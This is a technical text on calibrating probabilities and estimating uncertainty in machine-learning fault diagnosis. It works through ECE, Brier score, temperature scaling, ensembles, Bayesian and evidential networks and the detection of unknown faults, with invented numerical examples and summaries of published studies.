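A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability. For each bin, it plots the observed frequency against the average stated probability. The points of a calibrated model lie close to the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - c_b|$$

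Here $n_b$ is the number of the $N$ cases that fall in bin $b$, $o_b$ is the observed frequency in that bin and $c_b$ is the average stated probability.

Suppose a monitoring system raises 1,000 fault alarms, each with a stated probability that the fault is real, and mechanics inspect every machine. The figures below are invented.

| Stated probability | Alarms | Average stated probability | Real faults | Share real | Gap |
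|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 52 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 96 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 378 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the alarms gives 0.003 + 0.007 + 0.0165 + 0.026 + 0.0585, an ECE of 0.111. On average, the stated probabilities are 11 percentage points too high. The last row matters most in practice. From its probabilities, we would expect 13 or 14 false alarms among 450, but the mechanics found 72. The largest gap in any bin, 0.13, is the maximum calibration error. With several fault types, researchers usually make the same calculation for the top label, comparing its stated probability with how often it is correct.

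Two other measures, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), need no bins. The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a real fault and 0 for a false alarm. An alarm at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is real and 0.81 if it is false. The NLL is the cross-entropy loss calculated on held-out data, and the same alarm adds 0.11 if it is real and 2.30 if it is false. At 99.9%, a false alarm adds 0.998 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the NLL. The Brier penalty for one case cannot exceed 1, but the NLL penalty has no limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate the NLL.

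On average, both scores are lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Both also improve when a model better separates faulty machines from healthy ones, which ECE does not measure. A poor Brier score can therefore come from poor calibration or poor separation, so it makes sense to report it alongside ECE.

### How bins and rare faults mislead

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 alarms from one pump have a stated probability of 82% and 95 are real, while 100 alarms from another have a stated probability of 88% and 75 are real. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, the average stated probability is 85% and 85% of the alarms are real, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% gives a gap of 13 points in each half.

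Narrow bins can give even a perfectly calibrated model a large expected calibration error (ECE), because each bin holds few predictions. If such a model puts ten alarms at 80% into one bin, chance alone moves the observed share of correct alarms away from 80% by almost 10 points on average. With 200 alarms in the bin, the figure is about 2 points. ECE values from studies with different bins or test sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

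When faults are rare, the expected calibration error (ECE) can hide serious errors because healthy cases dominate the average. Suppose a model checks 10,000 machines and is perfectly calibrated on the 9,900 that it rates as almost certainly healthy. It assigns a 95% fault probability to the other 100, of which only 60 are faulty. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035, which looks excellent even though the probabilities behind the alarms are 35 percentage points too high. Calculating the error separately for the alarms, or for each fault type, exposes this. The Brier score also looks small when faults are rare. If 1% of machines are faulty, a model that outputs 1% for every machine scores 0.0099, so a useful model has to score lower than that.

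Engineers often balance training data by duplicating rare fault cases or discarding healthy ones. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, warn that models trained on the balanced data typically overestimate the probability of rare faults. They recommend moving the alarm threshold instead, which does not distort the probabilities.

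The proportions in their own simulated data, for the electrically driven valves of a space launcher, show how much is at stake. Three-quarters of the cases in their calibration data contain a fault, against 15% in their final validation data. If the proportions are the only difference, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a fault by

$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.75/0.25} \approx 0.059$$

If a predicted 90% chance of a fault is correct on the calibration data, the odds of a fault are 9 to 1. Faults are rarer in the validation data, so the same prediction there corresponds to odds of about 0.53 to 1, or a probability of about 35%. Faults may be rarer still in a real plant.

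### Whether current networks are still overconfident

Guo and colleagues' finding does not hold for every later network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that the three most recent of six image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its probabilities were lower than its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

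The pattern changed when Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to four medical image collections, which ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images. On these collections, convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. Industrial datasets are closer to these collections than to ImageNet in size, number of classes and unevenness of class sizes.

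Other medical studies from 2026 found both overconfidence and underconfidence. The network in *DUET-Net*, which classifies brain scans, was mildly overconfident on all three of its datasets. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that three networks for classifying cervical cells were underconfident, in a study where most configurations exceeded 99% accuracy. A network's age or type therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it is overconfident or underconfident, so a plant has to measure this on its own labelled cases.

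### Recalibrating a trained model

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling leave the trained network unchanged. They learn a correction from a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training so that the network cannot have memorised it. Basora and colleagues recommend setting aside about 20% of the data.

The calibration set should also come from assets that are absent from the training data. Vieira and colleagues' Paderborn network was nearly perfect on familiar bearings, so recalibrating it on those bearings would leave its stated probabilities close to 100%, which would be badly wrong for the next bearing installed. The number of assets limits how informative the calibration set can be. Basora and colleagues split their data by complete simulated run before cutting the runs into overlapping windows, so their 635,440 calibration windows came from only 240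 runs.

Platt scaling applies to a yes-or-no decision with a single score $z$. An engineer records the network's score for every calibration case, then finds the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest NLL for

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

From then on, $q$ replaces the original probability. A score of 3, which originally meant 95%, means 75% with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$. The factor $a$ stretches or compresses all the scores, while $b$ shifts them towards one answer. When only the fault rate changes, the shift is the right correction, because multiplying the odds by 0.059, as in the valve example, is the same as setting $a = 1$ and $b = -2.83$.

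Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The procedure sorts the calibration cases by score and averages neighbours that violate this order. Suppose six cases, from lowest score to highest, are healthy, faulty, healthy, healthy, faulty and faulty, which gives fault frequencies of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second value exceeds the third, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 1/2. That still exceeds the fourth, so all three become 1/3. The final probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. With enough data, the method can follow any rising curve, but in this example it assigns a fault probability of 100% to every high score on the evidence of two cases.

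Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. The engineer tries different values of $T$ on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest NLL. With $T = 2$, the gearbox scores (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0). The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the probability of a cracked tooth falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Cracked tooth is still the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and one below 1 raises it. For a yes-or-no decision, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. It therefore cannot make the shift that a changed fault rate requires.

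A correction with more parameters can make calibration worse by overfitting. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 110-layer network from 16.53% to 4.99% with isotonic regression and to 1.26% with temperature scaling. They also tried matrix scaling, which gives every pair of classes a weight and every class a bias, for a total of 10,100 parameters with 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

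Isotonic regression can still be the better choice when data is plentiful. It produced the best-calibrated fault detector in Basora and colleagues' study and beat temperature scaling in Hekler and colleagues' tests on ImageNet. On Hekler and colleagues' medical datasets, however, temperature scaling was more reliable. A plant with a few dozen labelled failures has good reason to start with temperature scaling, because it fits only one parameter.

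### When the error depends on the input

A single temperature corrects a classifier's average confidence but may leave individual probabilities wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the scores (4, 1, 0) to equal numbers of quiet and noisy signals, which corresponds to a 94% probability for its diagnosis. The diagnosis is right for 94% of the quiet signals but only 60% of the noisy ones, or 77% overall. A temperature of about 1.8 lowers the predicted probability to 77% for both groups. The reliability diagram then looks perfect, but the probability is 17 points too low for the quiet signals and 17 points too high for the noisy ones. Platt scaling and isotonic regression have the same limit, because any correction that uses only the scores gives equal scores the same probability.

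Input-dependent temperature scaling replaces the constant $T$ with a function $T(x)$ of the signal or of features that the network extracts from it. In the example, quiet signals would keep a temperature of 1 and noisy signals would get about 3.15, which lowers their top probability to 60%. The predicted class still does not change, but the order of cases from most to least certain can, so an engineer may review different cases. In a yes-or-no decision, a single temperature never changes that order, so the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence are the same before and after scaling.

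*A confidence calibration method for reliable fault diagnosis* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Vibration and Control* on 25 February, applies input-dependent scaling to machine diagnosis. Its abstract mentions strong noise, a condition in which one temperature for all signals is least suitable. But the function $T(x)$ must learn which signals warrant less confidence from the same small calibration set, so it can overfit where a single temperature would not. It may also return an unsuitable temperature for a kind of noise missing from that set.

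### Calibration during training

Another approach changes the training loss so that training enlarges the network's scores less. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class slightly below 100%. With three classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target is 93.3% for the true class and 3.3% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the true class's score exceeds each of the others by $\ln 28 \approx 3.3$, and larger differences increase it.

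Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by $(1 - p_y)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, a case whose true class has a probability of 90% contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so raising that probability to 99% reduces the total loss very little. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a more direct remedy by Liang and colleagues, who add a penalty when the training loss falls without a matching gain in accuracy.

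Researchers have adapted these ideas to machinery. In *Model Calibration Method for Trustworthy Mechanical Fault Diagnosis*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) penalize confident outputs and adjust the penalty's strength for each training sample, because a fixed penalty ignores differences between samples. In *Uncertainty-Aware Fault Diagnosis Under Calibration*, Lin and Li add a calibration loss to a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible parameters instead of one set. They apply the method to two bearing datasets.

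Training that suppresses confidence can make a model underconfident. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* reports a tissue classifier that was trained with focal loss and two other mechanisms that suppress confidence. It was 94% accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.247, and its stated probabilities were below the observed accuracy in almost every bin. Temperature scaling made the calibration worse. The temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 1.37, which reduced confidence further and raised the ECE to 0.327. A few very confident errors could explain this, because they weigh heavily in the NLL, but so could a difference between the calibration and test cases. Either way, engineers should check a recalibrated model on labelled data used for neither training nor calibration.

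### Results in machine fault diagnosis

*Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) used the Paderborn bearing data to transfer a diagnosis model from one operating condition to another where the signals were unlabeled. A "teacher" network labels the new signals, and a second network learns from the labels that the teacher assigns with high confidence. If the teacher is overconfident, as it tends to be under new conditions, wrong labels enter the training data and the errors accumulate.

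The researchers therefore recalibrated the teacher throughout training. Of four calibration methods, temperature scaling worked best. Averaged over 12 transfers, their method's calibration error was a quarter that of a domain-adversarial network, a standard method that trains a model to ignore differences between conditions. The comparison is between two complete training methods, so temperature scaling may not account for the whole improvement. The transfers were between operating conditions and may not have included unfamiliar bearings, on which the method might do less well.

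Hayat, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, tested their model on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark for chemical plants. They fitted one temperature for all fault types, using validation data separate from the training and test data. The model reached 93.6% accuracy. Compared with an otherwise identical model that ignored the reliability of each sensor, it had a lower ECE (0.037 versus 0.040), Brier score (0.095 versus 0.101) and NLL (0.182 versus 0.197). Both models had been temperature-scaled, so the differences measure the value of the sensor reliability information, not of recalibration.

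*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) reports a larger effect. Its system combines a probabilistic diagnosis model with a large language model that can overrule it, and temperature scaling reduced the system's expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 75%. However, the faults were simulated, and real machines may produce errors that a single temperature corrects less well.

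A reduction of that size is plausible. In the study of cervical cells, temperature scaling cut one network's ECE from 0.0726 to 0.0037 and left its accuracy unchanged to four decimal places. The temperature used was about 0.25, the lowest value the researchers allowed, so the best value may have been lower.

### What a calibrated probability leaves open

Recalibration does not make the diagnoses more accurate. If a network correctly diagnoses 60% of unfamiliar bearings, temperature scaling can lower its stated probabilities to about 60%, but the network will still misdiagnose the other 40%. Operators can see from the lower probabilities that they should not act on the diagnoses alone, but they need better data or a better model to diagnose the bearings more accurately.

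Calibration also does not reveal unknown faults. Softmax divides 100% among the classes in the training data, so a network trained only on healthy bearings and damage to the inner or outer ring must assign a damaged cage to one of those classes, and the probability can be very high. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far from the training data, the differences between such a network's class scores usually keep growing in proportion to the distance. The top probability then approaches 100%, and dividing the scores by 2 only makes this happen farther out. Basora and colleagues therefore added a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. Like many detectors for control networks, it uses reconstruction residuals.

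A correction is reliable only under conditions like those in the calibration set. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution, and Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could increase the expected calibration error on severely distorted images. A new load, a replaced sensor or a different fault rate can each violate this assumption. The plant then needs new labelled cases to check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are still correct about 90% of the time.

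## Estimating what a model does not know

Recalibration corrects a network's scores but adds no information about whether the training data contained anything like the current input. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers need a measure of how well the training data support an answer. One approach checks whether several models that all fit the data give the same answer. Another measures how far the input is from the training examples.

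### From disagreement to an interval

Suppose an engineer trains five networks on the same engine histories from different random starting points. Each network outputs a forecast of remaining useful life (RUL) and a standard deviation for the noise around it. For one engine, the forecasts are 40, 44, 52, 60 and 64 cycles, and every network gives a noise standard deviation of 6. The earlier variance decomposition then becomes a simple sum, the spread of the forecasts plus the average noise variance:

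$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the forecast of network $k$, $\sigma_k$ is its noise standard deviation and $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean forecast, 52 cycles. The five forecasts differ from the mean by −12, −8, 0, 8 and 12, so the average squared difference is 416/5 = 83.2. Adding the noise variance of 36 gives a total variance of 119.2, or a standard deviation of 10.9. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the 95% interval is about 52 ± 21 cycles.

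A plant that had trained only one of these networks would report ± 12 cycles. The lowest forecast would give an interval from 28 to 52 cycles and the highest from 52 to 76, although the data give no reason to prefer either network. Because five forecasts are also a small sample, the usual correction is to divide by four instead of five when calculating their variance, which widens the combined interval to ± 23 cycles.

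### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar answers. A function called the kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets how closely the answers at two inputs should agree. Given the training data, the variance of the forecast at a new input $x$, before measurement noise, is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Here $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, $K$ holds those among the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. Far from the training data, $\mathbf{k}$ approaches zero, so the variance approaches the first term.

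A common kernel is $s^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. With $s$ = 20 weeks and a length scale $\ell$ of 10 °C, the standard deviation after one noise-free measurement is 9.4 weeks at a temperature 5 °C away, 15.9 weeks at 10 °C away and 19.8 weeks at 20 °C away.

Exact training takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Exact training is manageable for a soft sensor with a few hundred laboratory samples but not for millions of vibration segments.

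The typical failure is a badly chosen kernel. With a length scale of 40 °C, the standard deviation 20 °C from the measurement would be only 9.4 weeks. The variance formula also doesn't include the measured answers, so a surprising measurement doesn't widen the interval unless the engineer refits the kernel. The distance between raw vibration signals is a poor guide to whether their faults are similar, because delaying a signal by a fraction of a turn changes every value without changing the fault.

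### Variational Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution with the training data to give the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible. Calculating the posterior exactly would require a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Variational inference instead fits a simpler distribution, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, as closely to the posterior as possible.

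The Bayesian neural network in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Droguett and colleagues, 2021) stores a mean and a width for each weight instead of a single value, so it has almost twice as many parameters as an ordinary network. For each prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from these distributions, runs the network once with each set and combines the outputs.

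Treating the weights as independent can make the uncertainty far too small. Suppose a soft sensor gives one weight to each of two temperature readings that have always moved together. The data determine the sum of the weights to within 0.1 (one standard deviation) but leave their difference uncertain by 2. Each weight then has a true standard deviation of about 1.0. The best-fitting independent distributions have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, because wider ones would include sums that the data rule out. If one sensor drifts by 5 °C, the true posterior adds an uncertainty of 5 units to the estimate, but the approximation adds only 0.5.

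### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a form of regularisation that switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at prediction time, runs the network perhaps ten times and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. An engineer can use it with any network trained with dropout, but each prediction then takes several runs instead of one.

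The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which is not necessarily related to how informative the data are. Suppose one unit adds 10 weeks to an RUL forecast and is dropped in 10% of runs. The program scales it up in the other runs to preserve the average, so it contributes either 0 or 11.1 weeks, with a standard deviation of 3.3 weeks. For a given weight, this figure is the same regardless of how many engines the training data came from. Zhou and colleagues mention a dispute over whether Monte Carlo dropout is a Bayesian method.

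### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points, as in the RUL example. Five networks need five times the training and memory of one, and each prediction takes five runs, which can be done in parallel. The method needs no special layers or prior.

Comparing the networks' answers fails when they all make the same mistake. The networks usually share a design and a training set, so all five may miss the same pattern and agree closely on a wrong answer. The spread of their answers also does not show how the result would change with a different set of failed machines, although that choice strongly affected Vieira and colleagues' Paderborn scores.

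### Evidential networks

An evidential classifier tries to learn its own uncertainty, so it needs only one run per prediction. In the version that *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class and sets $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $S$ as the sum of the $\alpha_k$, the predicted probabilities and the uncertainty score are

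$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. If a bearing classifier with three classes finds no evidence for any of them, every probability is 1/3 and $u$ = 1. If it finds 97 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 1/3 but $u$ is only 0.01. The network's output then represents a familiar kind of signal that really is ambiguous.

Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence on misclassified examples. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that when an example produces zero evidence, the training signal almost vanishes and the network stops learning from that example. A more basic problem is that labels give the correct class but not how uncertain the network should be.

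### Distance-aware networks

Distance-aware networks measure distance between learned features instead of raw signals. An ordinary network can map very different signals to nearly the same features, which would make an unknown fault look familiar. Spectral normalisation reduces this risk by limiting how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most $c<1$, the distance between two outputs stays between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times the distance between their inputs. A Gaussian process, usually an approximate one, replaces the last layer and gives higher uncertainty far from the training features.

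Such a network needs little more computation than an ordinary one. But its guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. Preserving distance helps only if unknown faults lie far from known conditions, and a small new crack might lie close to them.

### Flagging unknown faults

To detect unknown faults, a plant turns these outputs into one uncertainty score per signal and sends signals above a threshold to an engineer. For classifiers, a common score is the entropy of the average prediction:

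$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{c}\bar{p}_c\log\bar{p}_c$$

It is zero when the average prediction gives one class 100% and highest when all classes are equally likely.

Like variance, this entropy splits into the average entropy of the individual predictions and a remainder, called mutual information, that measures how much they disagree. Suppose two networks each give 50% to inner-race damage and 50% to outer-race damage. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one network instead gives 100% to inner-race damage and the other gives 100% to outer-race damage, the entropy is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement. In principle, the first result indicates an ambiguous signal and the second an unfamiliar one.

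For this task, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution signal receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three signals from an unknown fault score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four familiar signals score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The signal from the unknown fault scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. As in fault diagnosis, a high AUROC does not guarantee a manageable number of alarms.

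### A comparison on rotating machinery

Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery*, compared four models on the CWRU bearing data. One used Monte Carlo dropout and one was a Bayesian network, each with ten runs per prediction. The other two were ensembles of four networks, one in which all four shared the same design and one that combined two designs. The data had six classes: healthy, inner-race damage, ball damage and three positions of outer-race damage. The researchers left each class out of training in turn and measured how often the models flagged it as unfamiliar.

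They tried two entropy thresholds. The outlier threshold is the third quartile of the entropies on familiar validation signals plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. The tuned threshold is the value that best separates familiar from unfamiliar signals in the validation data. The table shows averages over the six tests.

| Method | Unfamiliar flagged (outlier threshold) | Familiar flagged (outlier threshold) | Unfamiliar flagged (tuned threshold) | Familiar flagged (tuned threshold) |
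|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 8.3% |
| Ensemble, identical designs | 93.9% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Ensemble, mixed designs | 97.5% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 1.8% |

The ensembles were better at detecting unfamiliar classes. When ball damage was the unknown fault, the two ensembles flagged 98.7% and 93.1% of its signals as outliers, compared with 54.9% for dropout and 47.0% for the Bayesian network.

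A plant should not expect the same rates. The tuned threshold uses validation examples of the supposedly unknown fault, and a plant would not have such examples. The outlier threshold does not need them, but it flags many familiar signals. If 1 signal in 1,000 comes from an unknown fault, then in every 10,000 signals the mixed ensemble would flag about 10 from unknown faults and more than 1,000 familiar ones.

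The false alarms could be worse on a new bearing. Jalayer and colleagues cut the recordings into segments that share 61% of their measurements with the next segment, then split them randomly into training and test sets, so the familiar test signals closely resemble the training data. Some ensemble thresholds were as low as 0.0001, roughly the entropy of a prediction with 99.999% confidence. The entropy of predictions for a healthy bearing the networks had never seen could easily exceed that.

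In a second experiment, the researchers added four kinds of noise to a fifth of the validation and test signals. When the noise was about three times as powerful as the signal, the mixed ensemble flagged 87% to 100% of the noisy signals at the outlier threshold. When the noise was about a third as powerful, the ensemble flagged 48% to 59%, and dropout flagged 18.5% to 38%. Both methods flagged about 10% of clean signals. Missing a slightly noisy signal does no harm if the diagnosis is still correct, so the detection rate alone does not measure how many dangerous errors went undetected.

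The ensembles took more than twice as long to train but processed the test set in under 6 seconds, compared with 14 to 15 seconds for the other two designs. Most of that advantage comes from using four runs instead of ten, since each run took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds in all four designs.

Other studies of machinery also report success with unknown faults. Zhou and colleagues' Bayesian network detected ball damage that was missing from its training data, as well as drift and other simulated sensor faults. *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025) reports that splitting a Bayesian network's uncertainty more finely improved detection on two datasets. Zhou and Zhao argue in *A distance-aware approach for reliable out-of-distribution detection* that Bayesian networks and ensembles need too much memory and computation for real-time use. Their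 distance-aware network detected all out-of-distribution inputs in tests on a laboratory gearbox. This perfect result may mean the unknown faults were easy to distinguish, and it does not show how the network would perform on a wind turbine in service.

### Sampling the posterior with a diffusion process

In *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) tackle the poor posterior approximations behind variational networks and dropout. Their method, DiffUQ, trains a second network to generate plausible parameters for a soft sensor. The parameters $\theta$ start at zero and take a random walk, which the second network steers with a push $u$:

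$$d\theta_t = u(t,\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\gamma}\,dB_t$$

Here $dB_t$ is random noise and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|u(t,\theta_t)\|^2dt-\log\frac{p(\theta_1\mid D)}{\mathcal{N}(\theta_1\mid 0,\gamma I)}\right]$$

The integral penalises strong steering, and the logarithm rewards end points $\theta_1$ that are more probable under the posterior than in an unsteered walk. At the exact minimum, the end points follow the posterior distribution. After training, each simulated walk provides one set of parameters, and the soft sensor combines the forecasts from several sets.

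The researchers compared DiffUQ with a single model and five other methods. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to the training steps and saves the parameters along the way. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) trains a group of parameter settings that repel one another. Mean-field variational inference represents the uncertainty in each parameter with an independent bell curve.

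In the first test, a linear model used light spectra to estimate the concentration of phenylacetic acid in a simulated 100,000-litre penicillin process. The models trained on 60 batches and predicted 30 others, which ran under a different control scheme. The second test used records from a real ammonia plant. The models estimated residual carbon monoxide from 26 measurements, training on the first 80% of the records and predicting the last 20%.

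The table shows results with 64 parameter sets, averaged over five runs. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated and observed coverage of intervals at many levels. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect point forecasts.

| Method | Penicillin calibration error | Penicillin $R^2$ | Ammonia calibration error | Ammonia $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.133 | 0.902 | 0.032 | 0.943 |
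| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.142 | 0.736 | 0.106 | 0.914 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.049 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.908 | 0.023 | 0.949 |
| SGLD | 0.204 | 0.899 | 0.020 | 0.952 |
| SVGD | 0.111 | 0.813 | 0.013 | 0.952 |
| DiffUQ | 0.043 | 0.911 | 0.008 | 0.957 |

DiffUQ did best on both tasks, though on penicillin its lead over mean-field inference was within that method's variation between runs. Mean-field inference came second in calibration on the linear penicillin model but was worse than a single network on the ammonia plant, where the model was nonlinear. Dropout was worse than a single model on both tasks. On the ammonia data, increasing the number of dropout runs from 4 to 128 raised the $R^2$ of its point forecasts from 0.896 to 0.914 but also raised its calibration error from 0.076 to 0.109, which suggests that the distribution it samples is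 wrong. The ensemble's results changed little between 4 and 128 networks.

Ma and colleagues left out post-hoc recalibration because extra laboratory samples are expensive, so the comparison does not show whether a recalibrated ensemble would match DiffUQ. The soft sensors were also small. The ammonia model has 26 inputs and only about 1,000 parameters, and sampling the posterior of a network with millions of parameters is much harder.

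### Whether the two parts can be separated

In the RUL example, noise accounts for 36 of the 119.2 units of variance. This suggests that more run-to-failure histories could remove up to 70% of the variance, but the estimate is reliable only if the method correctly separates noise from uncertainty due to limited data.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that these methods often miss part of what a model does not know. A network learns its noise output from the differences between its forecasts and the observed answers, so it cannot distinguish noise from its own systematic error. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 6 cycles and all five networks forecast 8 cycles too many for one kind of engine. Their noise outputs then tend towards $\sqrt{36+64}=10$ cycles, while their disagreement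 is close to zero. The total is about right, but all of it appears as noise, so an engineer would wrongly conclude that more data could not help.

The paper demonstrates the effect with a deep ensemble on artificial data. In a region where the curve changed rapidly but the data had almost no noise, the ensemble smoothed out the curve and estimated high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Overfitting can cause the opposite error, a noise estimate that is too low.

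Evidence from large classifiers is also unfavourable. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods, most of them on ImageNet photographs. For the 12 that produce a distribution over predictions, they split the entropy into its two parts and compared how each part ranked the images. The rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

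Yet engineers may be able to get separate signals if they don't derive both from one formula. Mucsányi and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a measure of distance between learned features, and the correlation fell to 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble for the epistemic part and learns the ambiguity of the data separately. Its epistemic score was higher for wrong predictions, while its aleatoric score was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. The aleatoric result is a little puzzling, since ambiguous inputs should lead to more errors. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the two parts interact, but that ensembles separated them best of the methods it compared.

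How much an error in the split matters depends on the decision. A maintenance planner who needs a safe replacement date can use the total uncertainty even if the split is wrong. A manager deciding whether to pay for more run-to-failure tests relies on the split and should check it directly, for example by testing whether forecasts improve when the model is trained on all the engines instead of half.

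A method for flagging unknown faults needs to be tested on that task, because its theoretical purpose is a poor predictor of its performance. Mucsányi and colleagues used moderately corrupted photographs as out-of-distribution inputs. The feature-distance method had the highest AUROC, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. A method that combines spectral normalisation with distances between features had the lowest AUROC, at 0.675.

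### The objection to evidential networks

Critics argue that the uncertainty score of evidential networks does not measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) hold that a correct score should match how much a model's predicted probabilities would vary if someone repeatedly collected new training data and retrained it. They find that evidential networks do not reproduce this variation.

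The training loss is the reason. In a common version, the network outputs a distribution over possible fault probabilities, and the loss is averaged over that distribution. Suppose 70% of the machines that give a certain signal are faulty. A probability of 0.7 gives the lowest loss, so the average is lowest when the distribution has no spread around 0.7, whether the 70% comes from ten machines or ten thousand. Developers add a penalty to prevent this collapse, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the estimated uncertainty.

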